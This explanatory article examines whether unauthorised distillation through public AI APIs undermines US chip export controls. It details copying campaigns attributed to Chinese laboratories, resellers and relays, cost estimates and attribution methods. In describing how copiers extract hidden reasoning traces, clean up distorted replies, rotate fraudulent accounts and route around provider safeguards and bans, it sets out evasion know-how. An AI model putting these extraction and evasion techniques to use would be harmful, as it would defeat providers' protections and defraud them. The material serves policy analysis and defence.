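# Public AI model APIs as a way around chip export controls, and whether restricting access can close it

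## How a public API can get round limits on chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the export to China of the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models. Such compute controls limit access to the chips or to the data centres that contain them. American AI companies also sell the use of their models over the internet through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's software sends a request, and a model on the provider's computers generates a reply and sends it back. The customer needs an account and a way to pay, but no advanced chips. It can also save the replies and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

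Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models at industrial scale, and argues that this undermines the chip controls. Anthropic has a stake in both claims, because it competes with those laboratories and has long supported the controls. If it is right, the obvious remedy is to restrict API access too. Whether that could work as an export control depends on what the chip controls are for and how the copying is done.

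### What the chip controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. An exporter needs a licence from BIS to send China a chip above certain performance limits, and for the most powerful chips BIS starts from a presumption of denial. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the stated aims as restricting China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, and curtailing its access to the computing and AI applications that depend on them. These aims reflect a worry about "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting commercial advances to military use.

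The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the larger effort as one to keep companies with headquarters in China from obtaining the compute "needed to develop and deploy frontier AI models". A company that serves its own customers through another company's API has, in a sense, deployed a frontier model without the chips. It can also get part of the way to developing one by distilling the model behind the API.

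The limits have changed since they were introduced. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips in 2022, Nvidia made two versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with the link between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS restricted both versions in 2023. In January 2026 it loosened its policy on Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider exports of these chips to China case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance" (TPP, a score for its arithmetic speed) below 21,000 and stay under a limit on memory bandwidth. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the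 volume shipped to US customers.

The controls limit China's supply of chips rather than cutting it off entirely, and they protect an American lead. An October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, cited by Just Security, put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for controlling chips rather than data or algorithms. Compute is detectable, because training runs need buildings and a great deal of power; excludable, because governments can license chip sales; and quantifiable, because the number of arithmetic operations is a rough measure of what a model can do. The output of an API is much harder to control. It is mostly text, it crosses borders instantly, and although anyone can count the words, nobody has a good measure of how many add up to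 a capability.

### Renting chips, using a model, copying a model

There are three ways to benefit from chips that one does not own, and they call for different rules.

Renting chips comes closest to owning them, because the customer runs its own software on them and can train whatever it likes. The chips sit in a data centre, often in a third country. American rules were slow to cover this arrangement. The January 2026 policy already obliged Chinese buyers of licensed chips to screen their remote users, and a rule in force since 19 November 2026 goes further. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres abroad to get round the limits on shipments. As Morrison Foerster explain, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips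 will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. At 21,000 TPP a chip, that threshold is a little over 570 chips.

A customer who uses a finished model through an API gets only its answers, while the provider picks the model, runs it and sees every request. Those answers may be worth a lot, since a frontier model can write software and analyse data, but the benefit lasts only as long as the account. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a model that customers reach through a commercial interface "can be withdrawn by administrative order at any time". The US government showed this in June 2026, when it applied export controls to access to a running model for the first time. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes that order as the latest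 step in the spread of controls from chips and chipmaking equipment to rented computing and then to AI systems.

Distillation leaves the customer with its own "student" model, which keeps working after the provider closes the account. A ban can therefore prevent further copying but cannot undo what the student model has already learned.

None of this involves stealing the provider's model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. A BIS rule of January 2025 put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) reported. BIS formally rescinded that control in November 2026. Even fully enforced, it would not have covered distillation, because the teacher's weights never leave the provider's computers.

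### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies commonly distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The dispute is about unauthorised distillation, which breaks a provider's terms of service. Companies tend to call this a "distillation attack".

In classic distillation, the student model learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word, which carries more information than the single word the teacher picks. Many providers no longer share those probabilities, so copying through an API now works mainly from text. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure.

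The copier first chooses prompts, which have to cover the target skill at the right difficulty and with enough variety. Good prompts are expensive to produce in bulk, so Libon and colleagues give the copier two separate budgets, one for distinct prompts and one for API calls. A copier with more calls than prompts can send the same prompt several times and keep the best reply, while one with more prompts than calls has to pick the most useful prompts.

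Next it collects the replies. Companies measure these campaigns in exchanges, each consisting of one request and its reply. The most valuable part of a reply is often the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer, because a student model trained on it learns how to break a problem down as well as the answer. Providers now mostly hide these traces or show only a summary. A copier can try to recover them by asking the model for the steps behind a finished answer, which Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude.

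The copier can then filter the traces it collects. With a mathematics problem, it can check the final answer, discard the traces that went wrong and ask again. It can also clean up the traces it keeps. Libon and colleagues tested a defence that distorts a teacher model's replies so that student models learn less from them. The distorted text often contained repetitive passages, and deleting them before training significantly raised the student's accuracy. The copier does this checking and cleaning on its own computers, where the provider can't see it or charge for it.

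Last, the copier fine-tunes the student, which means continuing to train an existing model. The software shows the student a prompt and adjusts the student's weights to make each token (a word or part of one) in the teacher's reply more probable. This method works at much larger scale than in the experiments by Libon and colleagues, which used a student with 3 billion parameters (individual weights), a teacher with 7 billion, and 5,231 school mathematics problems.

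A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A frontier model can both write the tasks and grade the attempts. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and that copiers may use a model to generate tens of thousands of distinct tasks. The student learns from its own attempts rather than by imitating the teacher's answers, and its developer has to supply the chips for those attempts.

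### What a million exchanges would cost

A worked example gives a sense of scale. It uses prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which Franzen (2026) reported on 9 November 2026 in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Everything else in the middle column is an assumption.

| Item | Price or assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1 million exchanges, 5,000 output tokens each | 5 billion tokens |
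| Cost of the replies | $40 per million tokens | $200,000 |
| Cost of the prompts | 1,000 input tokens each, at $8 per million | $8,000 |
| Fine-tuning | Student of 70 billion parameters, one pass, 6 operations per parameter per token | 2.1 × 10²¹ operations |
| Chip time | 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip | About 61 days on one chip |

The figure of six operations for each weight and token is a common rule of thumb. About two are needed to run the token through the model, and about four to work out how the weight should change. Multiplying 6 by 70 billion by 5 billion gives 2.1 × 10²¹ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned rule on model weights, is roughly 50,000 times larger.

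Sixteen chips would finish the fine-tuning in under four days. If rented abroad, they would use less than 3 percent of the 12 million TPP at which the November 2026 rule begins to apply. A 10²⁶ training run on as much hardware as that threshold allows would take more than ten years. The rule therefore seriously hinders training a frontier model from scratch but barely hinders fine-tuning a student model on a frontier model's answers. Even for a larger campaign of 16 million exchanges, the total that Anthropic attributed to the three Chinese laboratories, the same assumptions give a bill of about $3.3 million and a fine-tuning run about 3,000 times smaller than 10²⁶.

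But the ratio of 50,000 understates the computation needed to make the copy, because it leaves out training the model that is fine-tuned. If the student's developer first trained it on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, that took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the same rule of thumb, 3,000 times as many as the fine-tuning and about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ run. Somebody had to have the chips for that training. A copier can avoid doing it by downloading a base model that another company has published, but then its student starts from whatever that model can already do.

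The example also leaves out staff, failed experiments, any reinforcement learning, and the chips needed to serve the finished model. It assumes that the buyer can read every token it pays for, which it can't when the provider hides the reasoning. Most importantly, it shows what the copier spends but not how capable the resulting model is. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that foreign actors could not reproduce the full capabilities of the American originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). How much distillation contributes to Chinese models is disputed.

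Distillation reduces the need for chips but does not eliminate it, so two apparently opposed claims about it can both be true. The think tank IAPS argues in *AI Distillation Attacks* that API access alone lets a developer partly circumvent the chip controls. Anthropic argues that copying at scale itself takes advanced chips, so the controls limit copying too. The arithmetic supports Anthropic on base models and reinforcement learning, but the controls can do very little to limit the fine-tuning step alone.

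### What an API restriction would have to achieve

Providers have four main tools. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which come from banking, establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. Rate limits cap how many requests or tokens an account can use in a given time. Query monitoring searches the content and pattern of requests for signs of unauthorised distillation. Output restriction withholds or alters part of what the API returns to make it less useful as training data.

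An effective export control identifies the barred recipient, covers every route to the controlled good, detects diversion, imposes a penalty that deters, and leaves permitted trade reasonably free. The chip controls do not meet all five criteria, and no export control has met them perfectly. It is therefore fairer and more realistic to judge an API restriction against the chip controls' record than against perfection.

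Regulators have struggled to identify recipients from the start. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence, but a listing covers only the parts of a firm that it names. In November 2020 the Chinese company Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS did not list Honor, which went back to licensing foreign technology. Later rules depend on ownership instead. The October 2023 update required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a buyer headquartered in a country of concern, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The November 2026 rule, quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*,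 makes data centres and exporters investigate "direct or indirect ownership or control". An API provider also has to identify its customers, but with far less information than a seller of server racks has.

With both the slowed-down Nvidia chips and the foreign data centres, trade moved to what the rules did not cover. The November 2026 rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Secretary judged the risk of diversion there to be higher than normal. The Atlantic Council draws a parallel with spyware, which dozens of countries agreed to control in 2013. Some states never joined, and sellers relocated when one jurisdiction tightened its rules. Buyers can get an AI model through the provider's own API, a cloud platform or a reseller, or they can use a rival company's model that is nearly as good.

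Diversion means that a good sold to a permitted buyer ends up with a barred one. The chip controls assume that somebody can notice this after the sale, but Ansari points out that they provide no means of doing so. BIS has had difficulty inspecting even licensed users in China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* mentions the lists of warning signs that BIS has issued to exporters, but exporters' liability depends on what they knew. Diversion is easier to notice with an API because the provider handles every request, while a chipmaker loses track of its chips once they ship. The provider cannot, however, track its replies after sending them.

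Penalties for breaking the chip rules can be heavy. According to the Congressional Research Service, Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling its tools to a Chinese military university and paid about $213 million. The usual penalty for breaking an API's terms of service is a closed account. IAPS argues that the companies named in the 2026 disclosures presumably knew they were violating those terms and went ahead because the expected cost was trivial compared with the value of what they obtained. This is plausible, since a million exchanges cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

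Restrictions also have to preserve the trade that the government wants to keep. The January 2025 rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce it, amid protests from industry and allied countries. API restrictions could disrupt wanted trade more easily because they involve many more customers. BIS expected its January 2026 policy change to bring in about 100 additional licence applications a year, few enough for officials to read. An API provider would have to make the same kind of judgement about every account it opens.

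## The copying campaigns disclosed in 2026

Citing national security, Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The campaigns it disclosed in 2026 all got past this ban, so they are the main evidence of how well a ban on API access works. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can check its request counts.

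### 16 million exchanges in February

On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, a volume that would hardly be unusual for a small business customer.

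MiniMax wanted Claude's skill at using software tools and at agentic coding, in which a model works through a long programming task on its own. Moonshot also wanted both, plus data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller but more varied. The company collected Claude's reasoning, had Claude grade answers, and asked for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to use these versions to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

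A copier that uses a model for grading can also ask it to explain its whole method of evaluation, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found. The reply then contains the model's criteria for quality and its way of spotting errors as well as a score. A small grading campaign could therefore teach a student model more than you would expect from the number of exchanges.

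Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

### 190 million exchanges by September

Anthropic next accused Alibaba, telling US senators in June that the company's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges and gave figures for four other companies. The daily averages below are each total divided by the number of days, assuming for Alibaba and Moonshot that traffic ran for the full three months.

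| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | What it sought from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long agentic tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Reasoning traces |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Reasoning traces, grading, cybersecurity skills |
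| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Coding sessions and grading |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek alone sent about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. If the June count was complete, at least 122 million exchanges came after it, which would have taken more than 40 days even at the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million a day. More likely, Anthropic also found earlier traffic that it had missed or not yet traced to Alibaba. Either way, the traffic continued into July, after Anthropic had complained to the senators.

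The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model could learn. An agent typically sends a new request after each step, so a single programming task can take dozens of exchanges. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to its requests that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and used the results to fine-tune three generations of Qwen. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude, while Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their users' live requests to it.

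At the prices in the earlier worked example, 151 million exchanges would cost about $31 million. The real bill was probably lower, because Anthropic says the resellers behind these campaigns often pay with stolen cards or use stolen credentials.

The case of Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China) shows how a restriction can move copying elsewhere. Its researchers wanted training data on cybersecurity and first tried Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu then switched to another American laboratory's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers, because it judged both models' safeguards to be weaker than Fable's.

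### Google's case and the joint advisory

On 12 February, Google disclosed a much smaller campaign. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make the Gemini model reveal its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Alibaba's accounts, at their peak, sent that many requests to Claude in under an hour. The prompts told Gemini to reason in the user's own language, and Google inferred from the range of questions that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. According to Android Authority, Google declined to name suspects and attributed such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world.

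The US government's most detailed account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory that the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on 8 September 2026. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024, and that copying is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models.

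According to the agencies, the companies reach the models through the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, and aggregators that offer many models through one interface and hide who the user is. They also use transfer stations, which are unofficial resellers that serve customers in regions the provider does not. To save money, they buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. When a provider blocks one route, their software automatically switches to another.

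Against this the agencies recommend three kinds of measure:

- **Detection:** Providers should look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and for individual accounts with the throughput of a large company.
- **Altered responses:** Providers should subtly change their answers to suspected copiers so that the answers are worth less as training data.
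- **Shared intelligence:** Model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators should compare what they see, since a copier can spread its requests across all of them.

According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a provider might alter its responses to a suspected copier by reducing the depth of the reasoning, taking a different but still correct path to the answer, or varying the style. The provider should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes, but not the suspected copier, who would then find a way round them. This may be less effective than the agencies hope, since the same advisory reports that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. SecureWorld points out that the agencies also don't specify who would organise intelligence sharing between competing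 companies, or what legal protection those companies would have.

Some of the allegations are inconsistent. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before GPT-5 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 in September, so it cannot have used either to train the original R1. It may have used them for later models. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download.

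The government's claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model has a similar problem. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that the White House's Michael Kratsios had made much the same accusation in July. Yet Anthropic wrote in its September report that only one of its distillation cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu. It says the requests Moonshot relayed went overwhelmingly to Opus. Anthropic may have told officials more than it published, but its public account does not support the government's claim.

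The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Buying that data would probably add little to the total, since even ten billion output tokens would cost only $400,000 at the $40 per million used earlier. But the figure also leaves out the far larger sums that American companies spent building the models DeepSeek allegedly copied.

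### How Anthropic tied accounts to companies

The accounts used false identities, so Anthropic had to use other evidence to work out who ran them. The accounts in the DeepSeek campaign shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns at coordinated times, which is good evidence that one organisation ran them but doesn't show which one. Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers at DeepSeek using request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each request. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff at the company. For MiniMax, Anthropic also relied on the infrastructure behind the requests and compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product roadmap.

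Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The partners' evidence is potentially the most valuable because it does not depend on Anthropic's logs, but Anthropic does not identify the partners or say which campaigns they confirmed. The joint advisory covers more providers than Anthropic does, but it is weaker corroboration than it looks because some of its details, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, match what Anthropic had published in February.

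Attribution gets harder when several companies share a reseller. Some accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic could not attribute all the traffic on those accounts to one company. Its totals depend on sorting the traffic within accounts. It gives no error rate for that sorting, but says it has "high confidence" in each attribution to a laboratory.

Anthropic has good reasons to keep the logs private, since publishing them would expose customers' data and show copiers how to avoid detection. Outsiders can only check indirectly, by comparing release dates and by downloading and testing models whose weights are public. But 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that confirming which model answered a question in an online service requires knowledge of the service's architecture and its processing records.

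Published papers offer some independent evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples to fine-tune a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers establish that Chinese developers, including Alibaba, openly train on American models' answers, but they do not confirm the fake accounts or the millions of exchanges.

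### What the companies and Chinese officials replied

The companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the September accusations when Bloomberg asked, and DeepSeek did not reply to an enquiry outside office hours, according to 林. In June, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Less than three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of training on purchased transcripts of conversations with Claude.

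On 9 September a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the US agencies' allegations groundless and without legal basis (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The spokesperson did not address the particular accounts and dates in the allegations. A stronger criticism from Beijing is that the accusers have not shown their evidence. AI researchers made the same point after Kratsios accused Moonshot in July, and some credited Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

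The two governments also discussed the matter privately. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft, three people familiar with the discussions told Reuters. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against conduct that did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitments. Neither the Commerce Department nor China's Cyberspace Administration responded to Reuters.

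### Whether unauthorised distillation breaks the law

Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic's terms are similar. Google also treats unauthorised distillation of Gemini as a breach of its terms and says it may take legal action.

If Anthropic is right, whoever opened the accounts broke its terms. It is less clear that the companies that ended up with the data did, because a contract generally binds only the parties to it, and a laboratory that buys transcripts from a data vendor may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. Using stolen cards and API credentials is a crime regardless of how the replies are used.

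American officials and Google also describe the copying as intellectual-property theft, which is harder to establish than a breach of terms. The argument is also awkward for the industry. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over their training material. Chinese officials also allege double standards, saying that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. That comparison is weaker where the developer permits distillation, as DeepSeek expressly did when it released R1.

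### Identified, but late

An export control has to identify barred recipients and detect diversion. Anthropic eventually did both, in more detail than BIS usually can with chips. It could connect traffic to individual researchers and see which skills they were after. But it did so only after the accounts were in use, and often after millions of exchanges. The best example of early detection is MiniMax, which Anthropic caught before the new model came out but after more than 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

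Fast detection matters because a useful dataset can be small. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers used about 5,000 answers, which would take less than ten minutes to collect at DeepSeek's average rate in July. Their set was carefully selected and covered a limited range of skills, so ten minutes of traffic would not copy a frontier model. But a provider that takes weeks to recognise a campaign will usually be too late to stop it from collecting valuable data.

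Google, by contrast, says it recognised the campaign against it in real time, at a little over 100,000 prompts, but it has not publicly identified who was behind it. Real-time detection may be enough to protect a reasoning trace, but enforcing a rule against a particular company also requires knowing that the company was responsible.

All these figures cover only the copying that providers noticed. Nobody knows how much they missed, and some would be nearly impossible to detect. When a laboratory buys saved conversations from a reseller, for example, the provider's logs show only ordinary questions from the reseller's customers.

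## Resellers, relays and per-account rate limits

The resellers used in these campaigns also serve many people who have no plans to build a model. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes an open trade in which professors, students, software engineers and hobbyists buy access to Claude from transfer stations. A station takes a customer's request, passes it to Anthropic through an account registered abroad, and sends back the reply. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Anthropic sees only the station's account, so it can't easily tell who is using the model or how many people share the account.

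### Who sells and who buys

Few sellers handle every step. According to Qian, some merchants acquire accounts in bulk, the stations pool those accounts and sell access to them, and smaller resellers repackage the access for individual buyers. In one office building in Beijing's Haidian district, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 services and found that individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the paper was finished.

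The Chinese government also disapproves of the trade. Qian notes that offering an AI service without registering it is illegal in China, although small stations usually go unpunished. Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*, reports that the Ministry of State Security warned developers about the stations in June 2026, citing privacy breaches and illicit data trading.

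Many buyers have no other dependable way to use the models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its API in China. People there can generally still use ChatGPT by disguising their location, but Anthropic bans accounts it suspects belong to people in China. Users often complain of losing their accounts without warning, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*. With a transfer station, the seller has to deal with the bans.

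Academic researchers are among the resellers' customers. Zhang and colleagues searched the published code of papers from two major 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that called a language model through an API, 21 of which used at least one unofficial reseller. They then searched other code for the resellers' web addresses and counted 187 papers that had relied on such services, most of them by authors at institutions in places such as China where access is restricted.

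### Prices and size of the market

Low prices attract buyers too. Qian reports that sellers usually charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, roughly 85 percent off. Among the 49 stations that Lenhard (2026) tracks in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, the ten cheapest have median discounts of 94 to 98 percent. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60.

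Sellers can charge so little because they often pay little or nothing for access. They divide flat-rate subscriptions among many users, resell free trial credit, or pay with stolen cards. Some also cheat their customers. At 95 percent off, the million exchanges that cost $208,000 at list price in the earlier example would cost a copier about $10,000, provided the replies came from the advertised model.

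The best measurement of the market's size comes from the security company Team Cymru, which scanned the internet for servers running the software that stations typically use. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the company confirmed 10,867 servers in eight days and later more than 80,000. The servers in the first count were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them. There are probably far fewer businesses than servers, since one operator can run many servers, but the scan would have missed stations that use other software.

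Team Cymru measured the traffic of some servers in the United States. Seventeen of them sent about 81 gigabytes to Anthropic's API and received 1.4 gigabytes back. Team Cymru thought this could fit large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't read the requests. Ordinary coding agents would produce a similar imbalance, because they typically resend the whole conversation at every step.

Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 services, 40 of which accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose in the days after American companies released new models. The rise could reflect laboratories hurrying to copy a new model or programmers hurrying to try it, and Chainalysis says its data can't confirm the cause.

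### Whether buyers get the model they paid for

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services in depth, with eight models at each. They used a fingerprinting method that identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed the test and three more differed markedly from the official model. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 answered more like a small, freely downloadable Chinese model. The method wrongly flagged only 3 percent of honest services in a controlled trial, so false alarms can't explain most of the failures.

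Their most striking result is harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API but about 37 percent through the three resellers. Qian cites this drop as evidence that resellers swap models, but the fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three, so something else, such as changed settings or instructions, may have caused it.

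*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later test of more services and newer models, compared answers from 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with answers from the official APIs. It found differences at seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price, but at only two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few resellers, a gap that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time even if price made no difference. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests, and at least one charged for the extra tokens, so customers can save less than the per-token discount suggests.

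Wu and colleagues tested a non-random sample of resellers. They ran the tests from the United States and required an English interface and payment by card or PayPal, so their results may not hold for the stations that most people in China use. When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 reseller-model pairs had gained or lost a warning.

Fraud by resellers gives the American companies some accidental protection, because a lab that buys cheap "Claude" answers may end up training on a much weaker model's answers. This wouldn't have helped against the campaigns Anthropic counted, because those requests did reach Claude.

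### Cloud platforms and routing services

Large companies have other routes. ByteDance and Ant Group reportedly reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*). When access goes through a cloud service, the cloud company deals with the customer, so Anthropic depends partly on that company's checks.

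Model-routing services such as OpenRouter give developers access to many companies' models through one account. Qian distinguishes them from transfer stations because they have agreements with the providers and charge standard rates. *KeyPooling* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter alone handled about 2 percent of all the tokens that language models processed worldwide in May 2026. An account limit that treated such a service as a single customer would cut off thousands of legitimate developers.

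Some customers also have agreements under which the provider doesn't store the content of their requests. The provider can still count these requests, but it can't read them later. Anthropic found that a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic offers no service had reached Claude through such an agreement.

### Moonshot, MiniMax and SenseTime

Three cases in Anthropic's September report involve companies that obtained replies to other people's questions. Anthropic is the only source for all three.

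Moonshot ran a relay that gave customers Claude's answers when they thought they were using Kimi. In one ten-day period, it sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that appeared to be mainly in Singapore and Japan. It saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training.

The relay let Moonshot use Anthropic's chips to answer its customers, who supplied varied, realistic prompts for free. Because real people had written the requests, they also looked like ordinary use. The relay compromised the customers' privacy. One user, who Anthropic believes has links to the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data about a person tracked by cameras in Chengdu. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned enterprise exposed working passwords. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot had told its customers where their data was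 going.

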